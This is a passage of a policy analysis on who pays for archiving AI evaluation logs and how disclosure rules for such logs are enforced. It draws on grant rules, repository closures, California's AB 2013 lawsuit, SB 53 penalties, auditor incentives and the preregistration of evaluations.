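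The National Academies distinguish between an active repository, where people can search and analyse data, and a long-term archive, where data are safe but hard to use. The group could keep its transcripts in an active repository and, after a few years, move the environment files to an archive without promising that they will still run. Someone who needed the environment could then pay to get it working again.

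Transcripts and other saved records are useful even without a working environment. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four errors in two public leaderboards, one of them Kapoor and colleagues', all found from files the leaderboards had released, without running an agent. The paper notes that scaffolds, customer simulators and graders get new versions every few weeks, so one leaderboard can contain scores from many versions. It also notes that a program that counts a model call twice still produces a believable cost, so published running costs need some caution too.

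### A single payment for permanent storage

Storage bills continue after a research grant ends. One solution is an endowment, a sum that the group invests at the start to cover all future bills. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) notes that paper survives neglect well, while digital files need continual care and funding.

Suppose the first year's storage costs *C*, due immediately. The price falls by a share *d* each year, so the next bill is *C*(1 − *d*), the one after that is *C*(1 − *d*)², and so on. Money in the fund earns a return of *r* a year, so the group needs to set aside only *C*(1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*) now to pay the second bill. Each later bill needs (1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*) times as much as the one before. If that ratio is less than 1, the amounts add up to a finite total even though the bills never end:

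*S* = *C* / (1 − (1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*)) = *C*(1 + *r*)/(*r* + *d*)

If the first annual bill is *C* = $60, bills fall by *d* = 10% a year and the fund earns *r* = 2% a year, the group needs 60 × 1.02 / 0.12 = $510 at the start. After it pays the first bill, the remaining $450 grows to $459 in a year, when the next bill is $54. The fund is still 8.5 times the bill due, so it shrinks at the same rate as the bills and never runs out.

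The result depends heavily on *d*. The table keeps the first bill at $60 and the return at 2%.

| Storage price | One-time sum |
|---|---|
| Falls 10% a year | $510 |
| Stays the same for five years, then falls 10% a year | $750 |
| Falls 5% a year | $874 |
| Never changes | $3,060 |
| Rises 1% a year | $6,120 |
| Rises 2% a year or more | No sum is enough |

If the group set aside $510 and the price never fell, the money would run out in the tenth year.

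For decades the cost of storage media fell exponentially, a pattern known as Kryder's law. In 2012 Rosenthal and colleagues asked what would happen to digital archives if this decline slowed or stopped. The Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* criticises endowment models that assume the decline will continue forever, since exponential growth in capacity must eventually level off.

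Storage prices went up in 2026. In May, Backblaze raised its price by 16%, from $6 to $6.95 per terabyte a month, which it attributed to investment in its service. Kannisto (2026), in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*, announced a rise from €7 to €7.95 at the storage company he runs. He blamed hardware costs, saying that large hard drives had more than tripled in price within a year and that memory and solid-state drives cost up to five times as much. Fortune (2026) linked the memory shortage to demand for AI computing.

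The endowment is proportional to the first bill, so if a temporary shortage tripled storage prices and they then fell by 10% a year, the group would need $1,530, about a tenth of the cost of reviewing the transcripts. A permanent end to falling prices would matter more, because it would multiply the endowment by six.

The formula doesn't work for staff, because wages usually rise. One hour of work a year costs $60, the same as the storage. If wages rise by 1% a year (*d* = −1%), paying for that hour indefinitely takes $6,120, twelve times the sum for storage. If wages rise as fast as the fund grows, no sum is enough. The assumed work on formats, requests and environments costs $5,160 a year, which would need an endowment of about $526,000 if wages rise by 1% a year.

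A group can reasonably promise to store its files indefinitely, but it should set an end date for services that need staff, or find someone to pay for them each year. The National Academies say researchers can no longer expect anyone to store data "forever" at no cost. They also warn that repositories that promise to keep everything for a fixed period, whatever its value, may spend a lot for little return. This warning is a good reason to limit how long a group must keep an environment running, but a weak reason to delete 6 GB of transcripts.

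## Who pays for long-term archiving

Storing a set of evaluation logs costs little, but most of the bills come due after the grant has ended. Suppose the university group has a three-year grant and plans to keep its files for ten years afterwards. At $60 a year, those ten years would cost about $600, none of it covered by the grant. By then the student who set up the storage account may have left, and the files could be lost because a credit card expired.

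A research group could pay for archiving in advance, or leave the cost to its university, a public repository, a company that hosts files for free, or the people who ask for the data. A law can require a developer to keep its records at its own expense.

### Paying out of the grant

NIH (2020) lets grant applicants budget for documenting, formatting and de-identifying data, for specialised local storage, and for repository fees. They can't budget for infrastructure that the university already covers through overhead, or for fees to access other people's data. All the spending must happen during the award. In NIH's example, researchers who plan to share data for ten years through a repository that charges for deposits must pay for all ten years before the award ends.

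NIH therefore allows prepayment. Dryad charges once per dataset, so the group could pay the fee in the award's last month. But cloud companies usually bill by the month, and the group couldn't charge NIH for any month after the award. It also couldn't put grant money into an invested fund to cover future bills, because it would incur those costs after the award ended.

Universities interpret the general grant rules similarly. Georgia Tech's *PACE PREPAID DATA STORAGE COSTS*, guidance for researchers who buy storage in advance, requires the cost to fall within the award period and be proportional to the project's benefit. An auditor might ask why a three-year project needed ten years of disk space, so the group should explain the reason in its original budget.

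Northern Arizona University tells its staff that publication costs are the only expenses they can charge directly to a federal award after its end date. The wording covers "publication or sharing of research results", which would most naturally include a repository's deposit fee. According to the University of Iowa's *Publication Charges*, the university must record the cost before it submits the final financial report, so a late group gains a few months at most.

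Other funders have much the same problem. Some of the US agencies in SPARC's table tell applicants to include data costs in their budgets, while others don't specify. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, pays for data management if the university spends the money before the grant ends. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, reimburses data costs that arise during a project.

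EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and physical sciences, has an unusually long retention period. It expects universities to keep data for at least ten years after the researchers' period of exclusive access ends, and an outsider's request for the data restarts the ten years. It also expects universities to pay for this from the public funding they already receive.

### Changes to US grant rules

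NIH (2026) reviewed over 1,100 data plans and found many too long, so applicants now fill in a brief form. On it, they state whether the data will remain available for at least as long as the repository's or journal's policies require. The form sets no minimum period of its own, so a group that chose a repository with no minimum would be promising very little.

Applicants who want to limit sharing must give ethical, legal or technical reasons. Lack of money is not listed as a reason, and applicants are not asked how their group will pay for storage.

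NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) extends the form to existing awards, including those from before 2023. Since 1 October researchers have also been able to switch repositories without asking NIH first, as long as they mention it in their progress report. This helps if a repository closes during the award, but NIH may never find out about a closure after the award ends, because the progress reports stop.

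The rewrite of federal grant rules that OMB proposed in May could make deposit fees harder to charge to grants. It would bar grants from paying publication costs unless a statute requires them or the agency approves them in advance. OMB argues that publishing often serves researchers' professional interests more than the aims of the grant. The American Council on Education's summary, *Office of Management and Budget Government-Wide Regulations for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), points out that universities budget for these costs partly to meet the government's own open-access policy. Congress has blocked the proposal for now, and in November OMB was still consulting tribal governments, according to The Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

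The draft lists page charges, open access fees and "similar fees" for journals and other peer-reviewed publications, but not repository fees. A university could argue that a deposit fee is a data cost, which another section allows. But that section covers data that grantees use "to administer or improve the program", which fits a job-training scheme better than a set of agent transcripts. The university could also point out that the proposal still lets researchers charge for "sharing of research results" while closing out an award. An agency could reply that the draft also says a general requirement to make results public does not authorise publication costs. OMB could settle the matter by naming repository fees in the final rule.

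The proposal would also make it easier to end a grant early. The Congressional Research Service notes that the current administration has already terminated awards worth billions of dollars, and that the new text would let an agency end an award whenever it decides that is in its interest. Under OMB's draft, the agency must tell the grantee in the termination notice to stop work and take on no new financial obligations. The grantee can submit a short statement of its termination costs, and the agency decides which extra costs to pay. A group that planned to deposit its logs in the final month could lose both the money and the permission to spend it. It would be safer to deposit the item-level results as each batch of runs finishes.

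### Universities

A university usually lasts longer than its research projects, so it is a natural place to keep their files. It pays for shared services such as libraries and servers partly through overhead (also called indirect costs), a percentage it adds to each grant.

Overhead income is less secure than it was. NAICU, an association of private colleges, reports in *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking* that the administration proposed a 15% cap on overhead and that Congress blocked it for fiscal year 2026. The May proposal leaves each university's negotiated rate alone, but ACE notes that agencies would have to favour applicants with lower rates when all else is equal. A university that recovered the cost of a good archive through overhead would then look more expensive than one with no archive.

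### Depositor fees, public repositories and closures

A one-time deposit fee transfers to the repository the risk that storage will cost more than expected, because it has to cover decades of bills from a single payment. If the repository sets the fee expecting storage prices to keep falling and they don't, it must use new depositors' fees to keep old files, and it will struggle if deposits decline.

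Depositing the data in a public repository avoids the fee. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs with EU support, normally accepts up to 50 GB per record at no charge. The group's 6 GB of transcripts would fit in one record, and all 206 GB would need five. Zenodo says it will keep files for as long as the repository exists, which it expects to be as long as CERN exists. The UK Data Service accepts data from government-funded social science projects on similar terms.

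These services depend on their funders, and repositories close fairly often. *Disappearing repositories* (Strecker et al., 2023) identified 191 research data repositories that had shut down, about 6% of those listed in an international registry. Their median age at closure was 12 years. About 44% of the closed repositories had moved their data to another repository, and 12% still offered limited access. The researchers found neither arrangement for the rest, which make up at least 44%.

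Since 2025, changes in policy or funding have disrupted several US government data collections. In January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed web pages and datasets to comply with an executive order on gender, and in February a federal judge ordered it to restore many of them. In May the weather agency NOAA stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had led the project and resumed the series later that year. Harvard Law School's library copied more than 311,000 datasets from the government's catalogue, Data.gov.

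Outsiders could rescue these datasets because they were open. By contrast, the Demographic and Health Surveys, a US-funded programme covering households in about 90 countries, required researchers to register and describe their project before downloading anything. When the US government froze foreign aid in early 2025, the files still existed, but nobody was there to approve new requests for access. The Gates Foundation later paid to continue part of the work.

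The group's 120 restricted attack transcripts have the same weakness. Anyone can copy the other 2,880, but access to the restricted ones depends on one institution continuing to employ someone to answer requests. Their deposit agreement should therefore name a second institution to take over if the first stops answering requests.

### Free hosting by companies

Companies host much of the public evidence about AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues keep their logs on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the whole field, and Batzner and colleagues keep their shared results there too. Hugging Face has offered free space for public files on a "best-effort" basis, and 100 GB for private files on a free account. This is enough space for either version of the 200-task test if the files are public, but the offer does not guarantee that they will be kept for ten years.

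Nvidia confirmed in September that it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and makes its own models, so it would be hosting evidence about its customers and competitors. Nvidia has little reason to delete unflattering logs that people may already have copied. The more likely risk is a new limit on free storage, since a promise of openness doesn't cover how much a user can store or for how long.

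A company can stop supporting a public archive, as Meta did when it shut down Papers with Code in July 2025. The site collected benchmark scores from thousands of papers and was for years the easiest place to look up the best result on a test. Copies of the data survive because the site had published it under an open licence, but Meta no longer maintains the tables.

Researchers can still use a commercial host for everyday downloads if they keep a second copy elsewhere. Anyone can check that copy against the published hashes. A funder could require researchers to keep the second copy with an organisation that has a written plan for what happens to its data if it closes.

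### Charging the person who asks

Under the federal research data rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency that obtains research data solely because of a FOIA request may charge the requester a fee that reflects its own costs and the grantee's. This fee is in addition to ordinary FOIA fees.

If someone requests the group's 3,000 transcripts after an agency has relied on its article, and the group spends five minutes checking each one, the agency could charge the requester the $15,000 that the checking cost. An industry association fighting an expensive regulation might pay that, but a graduate student who wanted to recheck the score probably couldn't. The rule doesn't cap the fee, although earlier versions limited it to the full incremental cost of obtaining the data. It also doesn't require the agency to pass the money on to the grantee.

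The agency could not charge the fee for logs it had already collected under its general right to data from its awards, because it would not have obtained them solely for the request. The fee also covers only the cost of obtaining the data, not the cost of storing it in the years before anyone asks. Few people have ever used the provision, so it would raise almost no money. Requester fees can reasonably cover unusual work, such as getting an old environment to run again, but they can't support an archive.

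### How long the rules require records to last

| Rule | What someone must keep | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grant rules | Records of the award, including data | Grantee | At least three years after the final expenditure report |
| NIH data plan | Shared data | Usually a repository | As long as the repository's or journal's policies require |
| EPSRC | Research data | University | At least ten years |
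| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted versions of redacted text | Developer | Five years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | Developer | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| New York RAISE Act, original version (repealed) | Records of safety tests and their results | Developer | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation, including a description of evaluations and their results | Signatory | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |

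New York's amended act follows California's closely, so the same five years probably apply to its redacted originals.

The three-year minimum retention period for grant records can expire before anyone needs the data. If the group's final report is due four months after its three-year award ends, it could delete the logs about six years and four months after the award began. If a regulation relied on the article in year eight, it would trigger a duty to hand over files that the group had lawfully deleted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the grant rules tell agencies to request the transfer of records with long-term value. An agency that expects to rely on an evaluation could then take custody of the logs and pay to store them.

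The Illinois audit report may be kept for decades, because the final five years of its retention period don't begin while the company has a frontier model on the market. The public, however, sees only the redacted copy. The California and Illinois redaction rules cover text that the developer cut from a published document, not transcripts that never appeared in one. The developer could therefore publish its summaries and delete all 3,000 transcripts the next day without breaking any of the states' retention rules. The Illinois auditor can ask for whatever it reasonably needs to check compliance, but the law doesn't require the company to keep transcripts until the audit.

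The EU code's ten years are longer, but what signatories have to keep is a description of their evaluations.

### If the developer fails or is sold

Under every AI law in the table, the company keeps the records of its own conduct. This costs the public nothing, but the arrangement ends if the company ceases to exist.

The Illinois law requires a "large frontier developer" to keep the full audit report, and defines that as a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue collapsed could argue that it no longer met the definition and could discard the report. A fall in revenue would not end the duty to keep the originals of redacted documents, which applies to every frontier developer. Neither provision covers what happens when the company is dissolved. The law also does not specify when the five-year period for keeping those originals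 begins, although publication is the obvious date.

A company that acquires the developer through a merger normally inherits the developer's legal duties. If it buys only the models and hires the staff, the logs may stay in a shell company with nobody to maintain them. If the developer goes bankrupt, the trustee could see several terabytes of test records as an expense with no resale value.

Some laws already provide for records whose owner goes bankrupt or transfers them. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to decide how officials will still have access to the documentation on a high-risk AI system if its provider goes bankrupt. It does not cover general-purpose models. The EU's clinical trials regulation requires the sponsor of a drug trial to archive the trial's main file for at least 25 years, and any new owner of the file takes on that duty. Under US bankruptcy law,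 if a hospital can't afford to store its patient records, the trustee must notify patients, wait a year and offer the records to federal agencies before destroying them.

A disclosure rule could require the developer to pay an independent archive when it releases the model. The archive would then keep the logs, sealed where necessary, whatever happened to the company. For a developer with revenue above $500 million, the cost of storing the 200-task test would be negligible. Even if it also paid a person $15,000 to check every transcript, the total would be about 0.003% of that revenue. The developer would probably object that the archive would become a target for anyone who wanted the developer's scaffold or the attack transcripts. It could largely address this risk by encrypting the restricted files and giving the key to a second party.

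### The dispute over unfunded duties

According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of the Shelby Amendment complained that researchers would have to spend time and money putting data into the form the government wanted. The same complaint applies to evaluation logs, and it is strongest when a rule treats large and small institutions alike. A small college has to buy or do without the repository, data librarians and licensing lawyers that a rich university already has. In a survey, Hofelich Mohr and colleagues found that projects with small awards spent a much larger share of their money on data than projects with large ones.

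Allowing groups to charge these costs to an award doesn't solve this, because the funder may not increase the award. If the university group spent $15,000 checking its transcripts and $1,750 depositing all the files, that would take about 11% of a $149,000 award, the average in the survey's smallest quarter, but only about 0.3% of a $6.56 million award, the average in the largest quarter. A small group might respond by running fewer tests or by not applying to funders with a release rule.

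The burden depends heavily on what the rule requires. If the small group used a program to flag suspicious transcripts, checked those and 200 others, and deposited only the transcripts, it would spend about $3,300, or 2% of the smaller award. Publishing the item-level results alone would cost almost nothing. Most of the unfunded cost is the labour of review, so a shared screening service from a funder would help small institutions more than free disk space.

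Small institutions also gain from other people's logs. A group that cannot afford Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 of agent runs can download the results and check them for errors, as other researchers have done. A rule that excused everyone from publishing would save poor institutions some money but leave them with much less to work on.

The fairest arrangement would probably give different payers different duties. A funder would specify a sum for data in each award, on top of the research budget, and pay it even if the award ended early. The university group would use that money to check and deposit its logs before the award's last day, and would give the 120 restricted transcripts to a university office rather than a named researcher. The large frontier developer would get no subsidy. A private firm with modest revenue and no grant falls between the two. If a law required it to keep logs,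 the cheapest way to help would be a public repository that accepted them for free.

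## Checking compliance and imposing penalties

Even when archiving is funded, someone has to check whether the files have been released and have the power to demand any that are missing. Medicine and academic publishing have long had release rules, and many people in both fields have ignored those that nobody enforced.

### How earlier mandates fared

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, normally within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Anderson and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that had ended by August 2012 and were very probably covered by the law. Sponsors had posted results within a year for only 13.4% of them.

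Part of the problem was that outsiders could not be sure which trials the law covered. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 made this much clearer, and the registry began to collect the facts needed to apply it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre then followed 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. They reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for another 964. The other 1,523 had no results on the registry.

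The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors who don't comply. Daily fines can start only after the FDA has sent a formal notice and given the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. They can be up to $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, or $3.65 million a year. The FDA sent its first notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and by the end of 2024 it had not fined anyone.

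The registry still makes failures to report easy to see. It lists each trial, its completion date and whether results have been submitted, so a program can identify late sponsors, and Goldacre's team publishes a list of them. Nobody could make a similar list for AI evaluations, because outsiders usually don't know a test took place until its score is published.

European rules also required sponsors to post results, but there was little enforcement. Goldacre and colleagues found in the *BMJ* in 2018 that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported 68.1% of theirs, and universities, hospitals and other noncommercial sponsors only 11.0%. A drug company has a department that files documents with regulators, while a university often leaves the job to a researcher who has moved on to another project. In the example, the university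 group might therefore be more likely to miss a deadline than the large frontier developer, even though the developer has more to lose from a bad result.

Journals have mostly relied on authors' promises to share data, which work badly. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested data from 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had said they would share it on request, and received data for only 122 (7%). Vines and colleagues (2014) requested data from 516 biology articles that were 2 to 22 years old, and found that the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% with each year of age.

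Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) tested compliance with a rule at the journal *Science*, which since 2011 had required authors to give readers their data and code. They requested both for 204 articles, obtained material for 44%, and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

Requiring authors to deposit files before publication worked better. The journal *Cognition* introduced such a rule in 2015, and Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) compared articles from before and after. The share with a statement that their data were available rose from 25% to 78%. When the researchers opened the files, however, they judged only 62% of the later datasets complete and clear enough to reuse. About half of all the later articles therefore had reusable data, which is far better than 7% but shows that someone has to check what authors upload.

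The Shelby Amendment's rule left enforcement to requesters, and few people have used it. A duty to release data only on request is hard to break, but very little data gets released under it.

### AB 2013 as a test of vague wording

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to post documentation of their training data. According to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the documentation must include a "high-level summary" covering at least twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected them, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Although AB 2013 covers training data rather than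 evaluation data, companies' responses to it show what "summary" comes to mean in practice when a law doesn't define the word.

The law defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning" by the developer, so the large frontier developer might have to summarise the 200 tasks in the example. The developer might have to disclose that it has between 100 and 1,000 test tasks and that it licensed some of them, but none of the twelve topics requires it to disclose scores.

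The definition also creates a problem for evaluators worried about contamination, because a summary that puts test and training data under one heading can't show whether the company kept them apart. AI researchers and two nonprofits argued in a brief supporting the law that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

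*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) traces how the wording became so loose. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. After opponents objected that the bill threatened trade secrets and used unclear terms, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary". They later let companies give the number of data points as a general range, and limited the law to generative AI.

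Goodwin (2026), a law firm, expected many developers to model their disclosures on the first ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that both companies gave only general descriptions. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three they compared, with some information on how the company acquired and processed data. Google acknowledges, in a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. The researchers concluded that none of the three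 was specific enough to protect anyone's privacy or copyright.

OpenAI has written a different kind of document for the EU, using the European Commission's template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one named model, carries a version number and a date, and answers numbered questions. Readers can easily compare it with another company's answers to the same questions and notice if an answer is missing. The template does not guarantee informative answers, but the document shows that OpenAI can produce a structured summary when the law specifies one.

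### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to overturn AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, xAI asked the court to stop Attorney General Rob Bonta from enforcing the law while the case continued.

The state argued that xAI had no right to sue yet. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, because xAI had complied only in part and the state would not promise to leave it alone. Weld (2026), in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*, reported xAI's complaint that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement. The judge then refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land describes his reasons on each of xAI's three arguments:

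- **Trade secrets.** xAI said the law took its property without compensation. The judge found that it had not identified any particular secret, such as an unusual dataset or cleaning method. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals".
- **Free speech.** xAI said the law forced it to speak. The judge decided that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which is not enough for an injunction.
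- **Vagueness.** xAI said the law did not define terms such as "dataset". The judge noted that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) slightly overstates the ruling in its headline. The judge found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and the law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional.

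xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed sceptical of its case and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

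The appeal could affect evaluation disclosure more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A broad ruling that applied it could put SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 at risk. Even the intermediate test that Judge Bernal used would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits, so California wants a more lenient one.

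A law on evaluations might also be harder to defend as consumer information than AB 2013, which helps people decide which product to buy. A summary of catastrophic risk mostly concerns people who are not customers. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they handle categories such as hate speech, because the requirement compelled them to express views on controversial subjects. A company could make the same argument against a duty to assess its own risks, but the argument would be weaker against a duty to publish a table of passes and failures, which contains no opinions.

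Trade secret law, however, makes specific disclosure rules harder to defend. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific "nuts and bolts" than for general information, because competitors can copy the specifics. AB 2013's vagueness therefore helps protect it in court, but it also makes the disclosures uninformative. A rule requiring full transcripts would face stronger trade secret claims, so it would need the exceptions that AB 2013 can largely do without.

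### Three mistaken assumptions about disclosure

Shen and colleagues use AB 2013 and the EU AI Act to identify three mistakes that lawmakers make about data disclosure.

What a law requires may not serve the law's purpose, a problem the researchers call a specification gap. For example, a statement that a dataset may contain copyrighted books does not tell an author whether it contains hers. To find out, she would need what they call membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. Checking whether a particular test question was in a model's training data requires the same access, which no current policy mandates. The evaluation laws have a similar gap, because an outsider can't use a summary of results to find grading errors.

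Companies may also fail to disclose what the law requires, or disclose it inaccurately. Shen and colleagues warn of this using the example of food labels, which campaigners often cite as a model for AI. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking random samples, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

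AB 2013 has the same weakness. It has no designated enforcement agency, no penalty of its own and no audit provisions. Shen and colleagues expect California to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows the attorney general to seek up to $2,500 per violation. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, so the total could be much larger. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect civil penalties. Honest disclosure may attract copyright and privacy lawsuits with far higher stakes, so a company could rationally decide to say little and accept the small risk of a fine. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in January that the state had not yet enforced the law.

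Even accurate information may not change what companies do, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Consumers may not understand a disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After the US required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, some manufacturers added sesame to products that had not contained it, which was easier than making sure no traces got in.

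This last argument is weaker for evaluation logs than for training data. A shopper can do little with 3,000 transcripts, but other researchers can find faulty tasks in them, as they did with τ-Bench Airline. That is useful even if no one changes what they buy. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing disclosure rules for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the material for everyone else.

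### Who can enforce the AI laws

The laws on frontier developers have clearer enforcement than AB 2013. The table compares them with the older rules.

| Rule | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US clinical trial results | FDA | $10,000 a day after notice, before inflation |
| California AB 2013 | Probably the attorney general, and private parties who lost money | $2,500 per violation, with no penalties in private suits |
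| California SB 53 | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue. The EU maximum would be $600 million. SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the violation but doesn't specify how to count violations, so a missing report might be one violation however long the company takes to publish it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

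SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, fails to report a safety incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The good-faith defence covers only the false statements, so it would not excuse a failure to publish. A developer that reports a 40% success rate when the grader wrongly rejected 12 attacks can argue that it reasonably trusted the grader. The argument is strong if staff had checked a sample of the grader's decisions, but much weaker if the company saw signs of errors and chose not to investigate.

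Because a company writes its own framework, disputes can depend on how its wording is interpreted. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with advanced hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so any penalty depends on whether the attorney general decides to sue.

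Employees are more likely than outsiders to know about an unpublished test. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the authorities, and lets them sue over retaliation. A clinical trial registry can identify late results without informants, but an informant may be the only source of information about an unpublished AI evaluation.

The EU has wider powers, which the Commission has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents do not settle whether a company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the company's interface or to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Running its own test would let the Commission check a score without relying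 on the company's logs, though the two scores might differ because the model or the scaffold had changed.

### Audits and who pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits that check whether a company followed its framework and met its publication duties. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its framework relies on a faulty test. To find that fault, the auditor would have to read the test transcripts, which the company may already have deleted.

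The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effect of this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where the law required plants to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Some plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

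The experiment changed several things at once, and a chimney's emissions are easier to re-measure than a model's ability to write attack software. But each change has an equivalent for AI evaluations. A state could assign auditors, pay them from a fee collected from developers, and have a second reviewer regrade a random sample of transcripts. Illinois does none of this, and its auditors will depend on their clients for repeat business, much as the Gujarat auditors did.

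### A genuine log from an unrepresentative run

An auditor who reads every transcript can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer chose which ones to keep. Suppose the developer's framework sets a threshold of 50% on the software attack tasks, and the model's true success rate is 53%. In a test of 100 runs, the model has about a 24% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer repeats the whole test five times, the chance that at least one score falls below 50% is about 75%. The developer could then publish only that test, with all 100 of its genuine transcripts.

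SB 53 doesn't require a company to disclose how many times it ran a test. If a company published only the lowest of five scores, someone would first have to discover the other four runs, and the attorney general would then have to argue that the omission was misleading. The company would find a good-faith defence hard to sustain.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking people to vote on pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best result from several tests gains from chance as well as from real improvements.

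### Registering evaluations in advance

To prevent selective reporting, medical researchers register trials by publicly describing them before they begin, including the outcome they will judge each trial by. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by one US institute. Before 2000, when the institute began to require registration, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome (57%). Afterwards, 2 of 25 did (8%). Treatments and control groups also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

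Registration does little if nobody compares the published article with the registry entry. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies that warranted a letter to the journal. The journals published 23 of the letters.

For the attack tasks, the developer would file an entry in a public archive before the first run. The entry would give the model version, the 20 tasks, the number of runs, the grader and the rule for repeating crashed runs. It could identify the dangerous tasks by a code. The developer would have to add a result or an explanation to each entry, even if the test was abandoned. A program could then list the overdue entries, as it can for clinical trials.

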